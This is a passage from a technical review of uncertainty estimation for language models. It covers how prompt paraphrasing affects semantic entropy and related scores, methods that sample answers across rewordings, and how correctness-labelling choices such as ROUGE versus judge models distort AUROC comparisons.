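Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found that sensitivity to prompt wording was lower in larger models, in models fine-tuned on instructions and when the prompt included worked examples. Results from small or untuned models may therefore overstate how sensitive current models are. However, mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, were generally more sensitive than models that use all of it.

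### Steady averages and unstable answers

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of several estimators under paraphrase. It used eight Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 47 billion parameters and compared five kinds of estimator: hidden-state probes, sequence probability, stated confidence, the probability of answering "Yes" when asked about a fact, and agreement among sampled answers. A language model wrote ten paraphrases of each statement or question, and an entailment model removed those that had changed in meaning, leaving about eight per input.

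Mahaut and colleagues tested whether rewording affected error detection by building ten versions of each test set, each with one randomly chosen paraphrase of every input. They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when an estimator ranks correct items above incorrect ones. AUPRC varied by 5 to 10 percentage points. The least stable estimator was the probe on questions, with a standard deviation of at most about 3 percentage points.

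This test was unlikely to find large differences because every version contained a random mix of wordings across thousands of inputs, so gains on some inputs offset losses on others. Switching all questions to a new template at once could have a larger effect, but the experiment did not measure this. On questions, most estimators other than the probe performed close to chance, and a score that carries almost no information can easily be stable. The sampling method averaged entailment scores over ten answers without forming clusters, so it was related to semantic entropy but not the same.

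Confidence in single facts was less stable. Mahaut and colleagues measured this only for the probe, which scored statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For many facts the paraphrases received nearly the same score, but for others the standard deviation reached about 0.5, which means the probe scored some paraphrases of a statement near 1 and others near 0. Translation also changed the scores. The rank correlation between scores for English statements and their translations ranged across models from 0.65 to 0.92 for French and from 0.35 to 0.87 for Polish.

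Ganesh and colleagues found the same pattern in the models' answers. They use the term prompt multiplicity when different versions of a prompt give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. Their tests were multiple choice, and they took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so random sampling did not cause the changes.

| Model and dataset | What varied | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Questions whose answer changed |
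|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat, Med-HALT (medical questions) | Order of the options, 20 versions | 34.84% (0.42) | 60.54% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Med-HALT | Order of the options, 20 versions | 34.55% (0.23) | 31.03% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Wiki-FACTOR (true or false continuations of Wikipedia text) | Paraphrases, 10 versions | 48.39% (1.19) | 42.32% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Order of six worked examples, 50 versions | 39.34% (0.75) | 17.14% |

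Accuracy stayed about the same because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, while others changed from one wrong option to another. On Med-HALT, the two Llama models were almost equally accurate, but the older one changed its answer on twice as many questions.

A single different answer in 20 versions is enough for a question to count in the last column. Adding versions can raise this share but can't lower it, so rows with different numbers of versions are not directly comparable. Only the Wiki-FACTOR row involves rewording. Ganesh and colleagues didn't check whether those automatic paraphrases preserved the meaning, so some of the changed answers may be correct responses to a prompt whose meaning had changed. Automatic paraphrases can be odd even after filtering. One in Mahaut and colleagues' collection turned a question about the city where Louis Renault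 was born into one about the "metropolis" where he made "his appearance".

### What uncertainty scores detect

A high uncertainty score could mean that an answer is likely to be wrong, or only that rewording the prompt would have changed it. To separate the two, Ganesh and colleagues called an answer stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produced the same answer at least 80% of the time. With 20 versions, this requires at least 18 to produce the same answer. They then calculated four detection scores on the default prompt. For each of 16 models, they averaged each score separately over right and wrong answers, and over stable and unstable ones.

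Across three datasets and four scores, the scores differed statistically significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 tests, and between right and wrong answers in 6 of 12. Semantic entropy was not one of the four scores. The closest score, entropy over the answer options, separated stable from unstable answers on all three datasets but right from wrong on only one. This is a crude way to compare detectors, because counting significant results ignores how large the differences are, and averaging over each model discards most of the information in the scores. Still, the pattern is what one would expect of a measure of variation.

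*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found that entropy can predict both wrong answers and answers that change when the question is rephrased. The study tested a model that answers questions about medical images. The original model changed 74% of its predictions on one dataset when the question was rephrased, although its accuracy was 78.7%. Fine-tuning cut the share of changed predictions to 13%. In the fine-tuned model, entropy from a single pass predicted which answers would change with an AUROC of 0.823. Leaving out the most uncertain fifth of the questions lowered the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3% and the share of changed answers from 12.1% to 5.7%.

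Kim and colleagues instead asked whether rewording can correct an error. When they combined about ten paraphrases with different instructions and decoding settings, 62% of the initially wrong answers became right at least once. This figure includes lucky guesses, so it may overstate how often the models knew the answer. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts on 65% of questions. For the median question in this group, only 13% of the paraphrases produced a right answer from Llama and 17% from Gemma.

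The paper uses "confabulation" only for errors that no rewording or other setting corrected, which is almost the reverse of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word. Seven uncertainty-based detectors, including SelfCheckGPT but not semantic entropy, missed 34% of these persistent errors and 36% of the correctable ones, although one might expect uncertainty scores to miss the persistent errors more often.

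The probable reason is that a persistently wrong answer needn't be the same each time. A model that has no information about a topic can give ten different wrong answers to ten paraphrases, which produces a high uncertainty score. A prompt that invites the answer "I don't know" helps identify such cases. After Kim and colleagues used such a prompt to exclude the questions on which the model expressed uncertainty, the detectors missed an average of 50% of the remaining persistent errors. These averages are rough because the detectors differed widely.

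### Paraphrasing and the entropy of answers

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured answer entropy directly. They studied models as stand-ins for survey respondents, so their questions had no right or wrong answers, and the experiment did not test error detection. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered five open questions on topics such as the country's most important problem, their main news source and their city of residence. Each model answered each question 200 times at temperature 1 under three conditions: a fixed prompt, spacing and punctuation varied between calls, and one of ten paraphrases drawn at random for each call.

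| Model and question | Fixed prompt | Spacing and punctuation varied | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, city of residence | 0.38 | 0.50 | 2.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, top policy priority | 2.08 | 2.09 | 4.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, city of residence | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.72 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, main news source | 4.65 | 4.53 | 4.05 |
| Average change, all 20 combinations | | +0.01 | +0.98 |

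Paraphrasing the prompt raised the entropy by 0.98 nats on average, and by 1.01 nats when the experiment was repeated with another random seed. Changing the spacing and punctuation raised it by only 0.01 nats. Paraphrasing raised the entropy most where the fixed prompt had produced the least variation, and lowered it in two combinations where the fixed prompt already gave more than 4.6 nats.

These figures do not show that a typical paraphrase has a higher entropy than the original prompt. Jang and colleagues pooled the answers to all ten paraphrases before calculating the entropy, so the result includes disagreement between wordings. If $H_w$ is the entropy of the answers to wording $w$, then

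$$H_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{w=1}^{10} H_w + I$$

where $I$ measures how much the answer depends on the wording. It is 0 if all wordings give the same distribution and at most log 10, or 2.30 nats, for ten wordings. If one wording always produces "the economy" and another always produces "health care", each has an entropy of 0, but the two together have 0.69. The largest increase in the experiment was about 2.1 nats, so disagreement between wordings could account for all of the increases. A user who sends only one wording would see none of that disagreement in the semantic entropy.

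The experiment also measured entropy over strings, after removing differences in capitals, punctuation and articles, so some of the increase may come from different phrasings of the same answer.

Another test in the same paper compared rewording the prompt with raising the temperature. GPT-4o answered each of 20 multiple-choice opinion questions 50 times in the role of each of five people. With a fixed prompt at temperature 1, the average entropy was 0.145 nats. Raising the temperature to 1.5 added 0.069 nats, while varying the phrasing, the order of the options and the position of the personal description added 0.417. With the fixed prompt, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer all 50 times. A model can therefore give the same answer every time under one prompt but different answers under another, and raising the temperature does little to reveal those differences.

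Liu and Chu found that typing errors moved a model's hidden states further than paraphrases did, with changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation in between. This seems to conflict with the results above, but Liu and Chu didn't measure answers, and a large change in hidden states can leave the answer unchanged. Their paraphrases also replaced only one to three words, while a survey question can be rewritten completely.

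### Evidence that paraphrases are often harmless

Dixon obtained more reassuring results when the prompt contained the evidence needed for the answer. He gave two small GPT models artificial scenarios with three possible states, whose correct probabilities were known exactly. He measured the probabilities that each model gave to a fixed set of responses, rather than sampling answers. He then converted these into probabilities for the states, using a formula fitted on other scenarios.

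The wording test gave each model 24 scenarios, twice each. When the prompt was paraphrased, one model's estimate stayed within a preset tolerance in 45 of 48 cases and the other's in all 48. Changing the order of the prompt had a larger effect. When the evidence came before the definitions of the states, only 34 and 39 of the 48 estimates stayed within the tolerance for the two models, although the information was the same.

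An estimator whose output never changed would pass a paraphrase test, so Dixon also altered the evidence. Removing some of it made the estimates clearly less accurate, and adding contradictory evidence moved them in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. Adding an irrelevant administrative sentence had little effect. The estimates' stability under paraphrase therefore did not mean that they were insensitive to the evidence.

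The results apply only partly to semantic entropy because the set of responses was fixed. Wording could not change the length or precision of answers, and no entailment judge was needed. Wording could affect only the probabilities, and the fitted formula can reduce that effect too. A stable score can still be a poor measure of uncertainty. The entropy of the response probabilities had a correlation of about zero with the true uncertainty before the conversion and 0.74 after it.

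The different settings may explain much of the gap between this study and the survey experiment. Dixon's prompts supplied the evidence and restricted the responses, whereas in the survey experiment an invented respondent's home town could be any city. A factual question that the model answers from memory falls between these cases. Rewording probably matters little if the model has learned the fact well, but even small differences in wording may determine the answer if it hasn't.

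### The missing test of semantic entropy

A search found no experiments that reword factual questions, recompute semantic entropy and check how well it still detects errors, although some may exist. The available studies test other scores, measure how stable answers are or use questions without correct answers. They show that wording can change the distribution that semantic entropy summarizes, but they do not show how often this would turn a low score into a high one or lower the AUROC.

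A direct test would have to separate the effect of wording from chance. Suppose a model gives one meaning with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. Ten answers to the same prompt will all agree 11% of the time, giving a discrete entropy of 0. They will split seven to three or more evenly 32% of the time, giving an entropy of at least 0.61. Two paraphrases could therefore have entropies of 0 and 0.61 even if wording had no effect. The experiment needs several independent sets of answers to each wording, to compare the variation between wordings with the variation within them.

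An experiment that varies the prompt's wording would need to change the template for all questions at once and grade the answers to each wording separately, because rewording can correct a wrong answer as well as change its uncertainty score. It should also report how many answers a fixed threshold would flag, because a new template could shift every score without changing the AUROC.

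## Experiments that sample across paraphrases

A model that has learned a fact well should give the same answer however someone words the question. On this view, disagreement between wordings is evidence about the model's knowledge, and sampling from a single prompt misses it. Several methods therefore sample answers across paraphrases of the question. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, call this perturbation-based sampling, as opposed to direct sampling from one prompt.

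### Splitting the entropy by wording

As in the survey experiment, the entropy of answers pooled over several wordings equals the average entropy within a wording plus a term for how much the answer depends on the wording. That term is the mutual information between wording and answer. If a program clusters equally many answers to each of $P$ wordings, it is

$$I(C;W) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{w}\sum_{c} p(c \mid w)\log\frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

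where $p(c \mid w)$ is the probability of meaning $c$ under wording $w$, and $p(c)$ is its average over the wordings.

The table compares three cases, in nats, for two wordings of a question about who followed Arthur Balfour as British Prime Minister.

| First wording | Second wording | Average within a wording | Mutual information | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Campbell-Bannerman | Always Asquith | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
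| Campbell-Bannerman 90%, Asquith 10% | Campbell-Bannerman 10%, Asquith 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| 50% each | 50% each | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

In the first row, sampling more answers to a single prompt would never reveal the disagreement. In the last row, one prompt shows all of it, so paraphrasing adds nothing. The scenarios Dixon tested, where the prompt supplied the evidence and rewording rarely mattered, are probably closer to the last row.

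The decomposition comes from Bayesian statistics. The original version, which Liang and colleagues give, averages over possible settings of the model's parameters instead of over wordings. When models that fit the training data equally well disagree about a new case, the data did not settle that case, so the disagreement indicates missing knowledge. *Mapping from Meaning*, by Cox, Xu and colleagues, replaces parameters with wordings but keeps this interpretation. It describes a model whose answers depend on the wording as overfitted to particular strings of words. But with paraphrases only one model is answering, and its answers may differ because the question is ambiguous or because a paraphrase changed the question's meaning.

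Small samples also exaggerate the mutual information, because entropy estimates are lower when they use fewer answers. If four meanings were equally likely and the wording had no effect, two wordings with five answers each would still show about 0.21 nats of mutual information. With one answer per wording, every within-wording entropy is 0, so the decomposition attributes all the variation to wording. The pooled entropy may still predict errors in that case, but it can't show where the variation came from.

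Cox and colleagues split the variance of the answers in the same way. They represent each answer as a point, with similar answers close together, and sum the variance over all dimensions. This total is the average variance within each wording plus the variance between the wordings' averages. Unlike entropy, variance can be computed without a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing.

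### Why rewording might expose errors

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, give a mathematical argument for paraphrasing. They represent a question as a point $x_0$, the right answer as a function $f^*$ of that point and the model as another function $\hat f$. A paraphrase corresponds to a small random move, of typical size $\sigma$, in a direction that leaves $f^*$ unchanged. For such moves,

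$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat f(x')]}{\sigma^2} \approx \|\nabla \hat f(x_0)\|^2 \sin^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of $\hat f$ and $f^*$. If the model responds only to changes that affect the right answer, the angle is 0 and so is the variance. The more it responds to changes that shouldn't matter, the larger the variance.

This result covers the model's sensitivity to changes but not its accuracy. If $\hat f$ equals $f^*$ plus a nonzero constant, the gradients are identical and the variance is 0, but every answer is wrong. Similarly, paraphrasing can reveal errors that sampling from one prompt misses, but it can't reveal a misconception that a language model repeats under every wording.

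### The same number of answers, spread over more wordings

A method that uses more wordings usually also uses more answers, which would improve the score on its own. Cox and colleagues separated the two effects by fixing the total at six or twelve answers and dividing them equally among one to six paraphrases. The baseline drew all its answers from one randomly chosen paraphrase. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (a set of real Google queries) and ran each test five times. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for GPT-3.5.

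| Dataset | Total answers | One wording | Two | Three | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6 | 0.756 | 0.795 | 0.796 | – | 0.803 |
| TriviaQA | 12 | 0.801 | 0.812 | 0.821 | 0.831 | 0.820 |
| Natural Questions | 6 | 0.602 | 0.615 | 0.621 | – | 0.620 |
| Natural Questions | 12 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.626 | 0.624 | 0.633 |

On TriviaQA, six answers spread across six wordings did as well as twelve answers to one wording. With six answers, most of the gain came from adding the second wording. On Natural Questions the gain was only about 0.02, and semantic entropy remained a weak error detector.

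The benefit was larger for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which its developers trained further on human preferences, than for the base version, which was trained only to predict text. With twelve answers, moving from one wording to six raised the AUROC of the variance score on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. On Natural Questions, the chat version rose from 0.681 to 0.731 and the base version stayed at 0.78. Cox and colleagues suggest that the additional training narrows the range of answers to each prompt and makes the model more sensitive to wording. The chat result is more relevant because most people use models with such training, though both versions date from 2023.

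Raising the sampling temperature also improved error detection for GPT-3.5, but it made the sampled answers less accurate. Paraphrasing did not reduce their accuracy, though this advantage matters less in the *Nature* study, where the final answer comes from a separate low-temperature run.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, also compared the two methods using equal numbers of answers, but with newer models. GPT-5-nano wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the model under test answered each one with greedy decoding. The single-prompt score came from five answers sampled at temperature 0.7. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy across paraphrases had an AUROC of 0.761 for Gemma 3 27B, against 0.636 for repeated sampling. For Llama 3 8B, repeated sampling was slightly better, at 0.731 against 0.705. The comparison changes both the decoding rule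 and the wording, so it doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrasing. But greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt each time, so all the disagreement across paraphrases must come from the wording.

The two scores seem to complement each other. When Taparia and colleagues sorted TriviaQA questions into low, middle and high groups by each score, the model was wrong on 17% of questions that were low on both and 83% of those high on both.

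### Gains that come from other changes

Other studies combine paraphrases with a new way of processing the answers. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to write three paraphrases and draw eight answers to each at temperature 0.8. They keep a paraphrase only if its embedding has a cosine similarity to the original between 0.6 and 0.95. The lower limit removes paraphrases that differ too much from the original, and the upper limit removes near-copies.

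A new procedure then clusters the 24 answers. It first groups answers that are identical or have very similar embeddings. An entailment model compares the rest, using a score that doesn't always require entailment in both directions. A last step reconsiders borderline pairs and splits or merges clusters if this makes the grouping more consistent. The final score is the discrete entropy of the cluster shares.

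Tong and colleagues tested each part separately on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, with 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from SQuAD. The models answered the SQuAD questions both with and without the source passage, which makes six settings in all. Averaging the AUROC over them gives the following:

| Input | Ordinary clustering | New clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 | 0.79 |

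With ordinary clustering, paraphrasing helped in three settings and hurt in three. With the new clustering, it raised the AUROC by about 0.05 for Qwen3-14B on the two sets of questions without passages, and made little difference elsewhere. Most of the improvement over semantic entropy therefore comes from the new clustering. A poor judge may cancel the benefit of paraphrasing because answers to different wordings vary more in form, so it more often puts answers with the same meaning in separate clusters.

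*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. Its method returns a set of options that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. For each paraphrase, a small classifier estimates the probability of every option from the model's hidden state, and the method averages these estimates across paraphrases. The sets were up to two to four times smaller than those from the model's raw probabilities. Most of this reduction came from the classifier, while the paraphrases mainly made the sets more stable when the wording changed.

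### Inv-Entropy

Inv-Entropy, the score that Song and colleagues propose, uses the similarity between wordings as well as the similarity between answers. It works as follows:

1. ChatGPT writes nine paraphrases. The model answers each of these and the original five times, giving 50 answers.
2. The program picks one answer per wording at random. It computes the similarity of every pair of wordings and of every pair of chosen answers. Dividing each row by its sum gives two tables of probabilities, $P_x$ for wordings and $P_y$ for answers.
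3. It multiplies them to get $P_yP_x$. The $i$-th diagonal entry, $p_i$, is the chance of ending at wording $i$ after starting there, stepping at random to a similar answer and then to a similar wording.
4. The score is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, averaged over 30 random picks.

Suppose all ten wordings have a similarity of 0.9 to one another. If the ten chosen answers are identical, every $p_i$ is 0.10 and the score is 2.30. If the answers are completely unrelated, each $p_i$ is 0.11 and the score is 2.43. The difference is small, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

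Inv-Entropy's AUROC averaged 0.74 with GPT-3.5 on five datasets of trivia, science, search queries, multiple-choice questions and arithmetic, compared with 0.61 for semantic entropy. A variant that used one answer for each of ten wordings averaged 0.68. Song and colleagues do not say how many answers they sampled for semantic entropy. A separate test on TriviaQA suggests that sampling more than two answers per wording helps little. Going from two answers per wording to six, or from 20 in total to 60, raised Inv-Entropy's AUROC only from 0.812 to 0.820.

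Temperature probably explains more of the gap. Semantic entropy scored 0.579 in the main TriviaQA comparison, the same as at temperature 0.3 in a test of different temperatures. At that setting, repeated answers to one prompt hardly vary, but answers to paraphrases of it still can. Inv-Entropy's lead in the temperature test fell from 0.29 at temperature 0.3 to 0.13 at 1.0 and 0.08 at 1.4.

The results for another baseline, kernel language entropy, look wrong. It scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on all five datasets, far below chance, and 0.155 on TriviaQA at temperature 1.4. Reversing its ranking would turn 0.155 into 0.845, above Inv-Entropy's 0.810. High values may have been treated as confidence instead of uncertainty.

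### Paraphrases that change the question

Disagreement between wordings is evidence about the model only if the wordings mean the same thing. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a meaning-preserving change as one that leaves the probabilities of the question's possible interpretations nearly the same. This property belongs to the rewording, not the model under test. The definition is also stricter than requiring a paraphrase to be a reasonable reading of the question. For example, "Who played Spiderman?" could refer to several films, and a paraphrase that names one of them is a reasonable reading but narrows the question.

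Song and colleagues make paraphrases in a second way, using a program called GAAP that swaps keywords for related words from a dictionary database, deletes some and recombines parts of different versions. The wording can drift far from the original. In six of the ten example rewordings of a question about which golfer won both the British and US Opens in 1982, "golfer" became "driver" or "medalist". Even so, GAAP's paraphrases gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's on three datasets with both models they tested.

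Paraphrases therefore don't have to preserve the question's meaning to produce a useful score. A model that knows the 1982 result well may still name the right golfer when the question says "driver", while a model that is guessing may not. But such a score measures how stable an answer is when the question is distorted, not uncertainty about the original question. The decomposition by wording can also no longer be interpreted as intended, because part of the mutual information comes from differences in what the questions ask.

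Most of these experiments do little to check that paraphrases keep the original meaning. Tong and colleagues' similarity filter removes large changes, but it can miss a swap of one important word, which may leave the embedding almost unchanged. Taparia and colleagues instruct GPT-5-nano to preserve the meaning but describe no further check. Song and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases may drift in meaning, and they give less weight to dissimilar ones. Changing the paraphrasing model or its prompt could also change the uncertainty score, even if the model under test stays the same.

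To guarantee coverage when users reword only the test questions, Xin and colleagues must also assume that paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same distribution of wordings as paraphrasing the original. Repeated rewriting that moves steadily away from the original, as GAAP's does, violates this assumption.

### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why a model's answers vary between wordings of a question. Cox and colleagues attribute the variation to the model's failure to generalize from words to meanings. Taparia and colleagues call it input ambiguity and recommend asking the user to clarify the question. The two explanations call for different remedies, because asking for clarification doesn't help when the question is already clear.

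Taparia and colleagues measure input ambiguity as one of three sources of uncertainty, alongside decoding randomness and knowledge gaps. They measure decoding randomness with the ordinary semantic entropy of repeated answers. They estimate knowledge gaps from five versions of the model, each with a small set of extra weights trained from a different random seed. All three scores are semantic entropies over five answers, but they overlap and do not add up to total uncertainty.

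The scores do not clearly measure what their names suggest. The knowledge score had an AUROC of 0.50 on TriviaQA for both models tested, although TriviaQA mainly tests factual knowledge. The five versions started from the same model and trained briefly on the same data, so they probably shared the same gaps in knowledge. The input ambiguity score was the best predictor of Gemma 3 27B's errors on trivia questions, even though most such questions have one clear reading. That score more likely reflects how small differences in wording determine the answer when the model's knowledge is weak.

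None of the three scores worked well on GSM8K. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.334 to 0.598, and both input ambiguity and decoding randomness were below chance for Gemma 3 27B. The paper gives two different rules for deciding whether an answer is correct, so the correctness labels may partly explain these results.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, test questions for ambiguity without using the model's answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes 20 rewordings of a question, and an embedding model turns each one into a vector of length one. They expect rewordings of an ambiguous question to spread further apart. If $V$ is the matrix whose columns are these vectors, the score is essentially $\log\det(V^{\top}V)$, which grows with the volume that the vectors span. With two rewordings, the determinant is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 if their cosine similarity is 0.9, and 0.75 if it is 0.5.

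This method identified ambiguous questions with 58.0% accuracy on one dataset and 55.7% on another. Half the questions in each were ambiguous, so guessing would give 50%. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.69 and 0.68, compared with 0.67 for labeling every question ambiguous. The method beat the alternatives that Li and colleagues tried, including semantic entropy over the rewordings, but it is too inaccurate to tell whether a question is ambiguous or the model lacks the knowledge to answer it.

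Li and colleagues apply the same formula to error detection, using 20 answers to a single prompt. With Llama 3.2 1B on TriviaQA, the formula's AUROC was 0.797, against 0.739 for semantic entropy. This is evidence for the volume formula but not for paraphrasing, because all the answers came from one wording.

### What paraphrasing adds to the cost

Drawing $M$ answers to each of $P$ wordings takes $P \times M$ generations, plus at least one call to write the paraphrases. At 20 tokens per answer, Inv-Entropy's 50 answers take 1,000 tokens, compared with 200 for ten answers to one prompt. Writing nine paraphrases of a 20-token question adds about 180 tokens. The model must also process each wording of the question separately, though it can reuse stored results for any text before the question, such as a long source passage.

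| Method | Paraphrases | Answers to score one question | Same number for the single-prompt baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Up to 6 | 6 or 12 | Yes |
| Tong and colleagues | 3 | 24 | Not stated |
| Song and colleagues | 9, plus the original | 50 | Not stated |
| Taparia and colleagues, input ambiguity | 5 | 5 | Yes, but with different decoding |
| Li and colleagues, ambiguous questions | 20 | None | No such baseline |

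Only Cox and colleagues kept the number of answers, the model and the scoring method the same while changing the number of wordings. Their count leaves out the calls that wrote the paraphrases, but these calls use few tokens when the questions are short. For example, dividing ten answers among five wordings would add about 100 tokens. This addition would be negligible for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer, but none of these experiments tested whether paraphrasing improves error detection for such models.

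## Audits of how estimators are scored

An AUROC depends on the correctness labels as well as the estimator's scores, so faulty labels change it. Free-text answers are harder to label than multiple-choice ones because they can express the right fact in many ways. Researchers usually label free-text answers with a correctness function, which compares each answer with a reference answer from the dataset.

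### Where the labels come from

Some correctness functions count the words that the answer and the reference share, and others compare their embeddings. A third kind uses a judging model to decide whether the two match. The entailment judge instead compares sampled answers with one another.

ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap measure, uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of this series divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An answer counts as right if its F1 score reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

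*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) gives examples of how F1 scoring fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies with a 12-word sentence that ends in "1813". The reference is just "1813", so the F1 score is 0.15 and the answer counts as wrong. Asked how many episodes a television season has, a model that answers "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", and the answer counts as right. In general, an answer of $L$ words that contains a one-word reference has an F1 score of $2/(L+1)$, so with a threshold of 0.3 every such answer longer than five words counts as wrong.

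Using recall alone removes this dependence on length. But an answer that lists several candidates can then be marked correct because one of them is right, as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They also found that the best threshold for several word-overlap and embedding measures depends on the dataset and on how wordy the answers are.

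Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation from a major collection of language-processing research. Labels came from judging models in 26 papers, word overlap in 19, exact or near-exact matching in 14 and embedding similarity in 11. Only six papers used human labels. Of the 61 papers with automated labels, 14 checked them against human judgment.

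Even a perfect comparison with the reference answer gives a wrong label if the reference is wrong. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judging models disagreed most and found obvious faults in most of them. One asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The answer is Donald Sutherland, but the accepted answers include several names for the Scottish county of Sutherland. Another asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year.

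### Random errors and shared errors

Santilli and colleagues analyze what label errors do to an AUROC. Let $A$ be the true AUROC, $a$ the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. The measured AUROC, $\hat A$, compares pairs of answers in which one is marked right and the other wrong. If label errors are unrelated to the estimator's scores, there are three cases:

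- With probability $ab$, both labels are correct, and the estimator orders the pair as the labels do with probability $A$.
- With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, both labels are wrong, and the estimator agrees with them with probability $1-A$.
- Otherwise, both answers are really right or both are really wrong, and the estimator agrees with the labels half the time.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

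$$\hat A - 0.5 = (a+b-1)(A-0.5)$$

Random errors therefore pull every estimator's score toward 0.5 by the same factor. The gaps between estimators shrink, but their ranking stays the same on average as long as $a+b > 1$.

Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random. If half of the answers are really wrong, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, and true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a formula for this balanced case, $\hat A = A(1-2p)+p$, where $p$ is the share of flipped labels. The same labeling method can lower AUROC more when the model under test makes fewer mistakes. If only a tenth of the answers are really wrong, half of those marked wrong are in fact right, so $b$ falls to 0.5 and the two AUROCs become about 0.65 and 0.60.

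The correctness function's errors can also change the ranking of estimators if they share a cause with an estimator's scores. In the invented example below, a correctness function marks every answer longer than ten words as wrong. One estimator uses word count as its uncertainty score, and the other measures disagreement among sampled answers.

| Answer | Words | Truth | Label | Disagreement score |
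|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Right | Right | 0.1 |
| B | 3 | Right | Right | 0.5 |
| C | 12 | Right | Wrong | 0.2 |
| D | 14 | Right | Wrong | 0.3 |
| E | 5 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 |
| F | 11 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.9 |

Scoring against the labels instead of the truth raises the AUROC of length from 0.50 to 1.00, because the two mislabeled answers, C and D, are also the longest. It lowers the AUROC of disagreement from 0.88 to 0.63.

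Santilli and colleagues show that any shared cause can have the same effect. For example, an unusual word can raise an estimator's uncertainty and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

### How much length matters in practice

Santilli and colleagues tested seven correctness functions with eight estimators, four models of about 7 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions. The models answered each question in one brief sentence. Changing only the correctness function changed the ranking of the estimators. Answer length did about as well as real estimators when word overlap or embeddings supplied the correctness labels, but it came last when judge models supplied them. The ranks of sequence probability, perplexity (sequence probability normalized for length) and hidden-state probes also changed greatly.

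Four people checked each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to find out which labels to trust. The two judging models, a prompted Qwen2.5-72B and AlignScore (a small model trained to compare texts), agreed best with the human checkers and were least affected by length.

Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE-L labels with labels from GPT-4o-mini on about 11,600 questions. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, averaged over three datasets, with no worked examples in the prompt. EigenScore measures how far the hidden states of sampled answers spread out.

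| Estimator | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judging model | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Mean length of sampled answers | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

Counting words beat semantic entropy on both models when the labels came from ROUGE. When the judging model supplied the labels instead, semantic entropy ranked first of the nine scores tested on both models.

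The change was probably so large for Mistral because ROUGE marked most of its correct answers wrong, as they were often longer than the prompt asked for. On a set of Google queries, ROUGE marked only 7.8% of Mistral's answers right, while the judging model marked 39.0% right. Adding five worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap, with ROUGE marking 20.9% right and the judging model 35.8%.

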